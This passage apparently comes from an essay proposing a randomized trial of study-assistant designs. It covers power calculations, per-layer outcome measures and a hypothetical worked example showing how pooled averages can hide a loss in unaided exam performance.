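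If a fifth of the participants drop out, each setting still divides the rest into two groups of 800. With a standard deviation of 20 marks on the exam, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 3 marks. The comparison between the fully single and fully separate versions would have only 200 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 6 marks or more.

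People would use the assistant for six months and take the exam. Six months later, they would sit another test, to find out whether any gain had lasted. Each layer needs its own outcomes:

| Layer | Main outcome | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary requests | Whether an answer did what the person asked, rated at once for a random sample of exchanges | How often people have to repeat a request |
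| Tastes | Choices between two unlabelled answers, in situations where the taste fits and where it doesn't | Corrections such as "stop joking" |
| Durable interests | Unaided test marks at the start and after 3, 6 and 12 months, from examiners who don't know which version a person used | Whether the person still wants the certificate, and which reminders were useful or unwelcome |

The researchers should ask about the certificate twice, a day apart, to separate drift in what participants want from noise in their answers. Participants who no longer want it should be able to name a new aim, so that the trial doesn't record a considered change of mind as a failure. But if people using one version of the assistant give up the certificate more often than people using another, the assistant is a likely cause, because participants were assigned to versions at random.

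The researchers also need to follow up with people who stop using the assistant. If half the users leave because a version annoys them, the exam marks of those who remain could still make that version look excellent.

Suppose the fully single and fully separate versions produce these results, with a pass mark of 60 in the exam:

| Outcome | Observations per person | Single regime | Separate regimes |
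|---|---|---|---|
| Requests met (%) | 300 | 95 | 86 |
| Taste choices matched (%) | 60 | 78 | 78 |
| Unaided exam mark | 1 | 56 | 64 |
| Average of all observations | 361 | 92.1 | 84.6 |
| Average with equal weight for each layer | | 76.3 | 76.0 |

If a company averaged all its observations, the single regime would come out 7.5 points ahead, because there are 300 requests for every exam. If each layer had equal weight, the single regime would still be slightly ahead. But the average student under the single regime fails the exam, while the average student under separate regimes passes. Separate regimes have the higher total only if each mark in the exam is given more than 1.125 times the weight of a percentage point on requests, and no trial can determine that weight.

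The researchers should therefore publish a result for each layer and decide before the trial how large a loss on the exam they would accept, whatever the other scores. If they set the limit at 2 marks, the single regime in this example fails by a wide margin. If the exam marks had been equal, the 9 points lost on requests would count against separate regimes.
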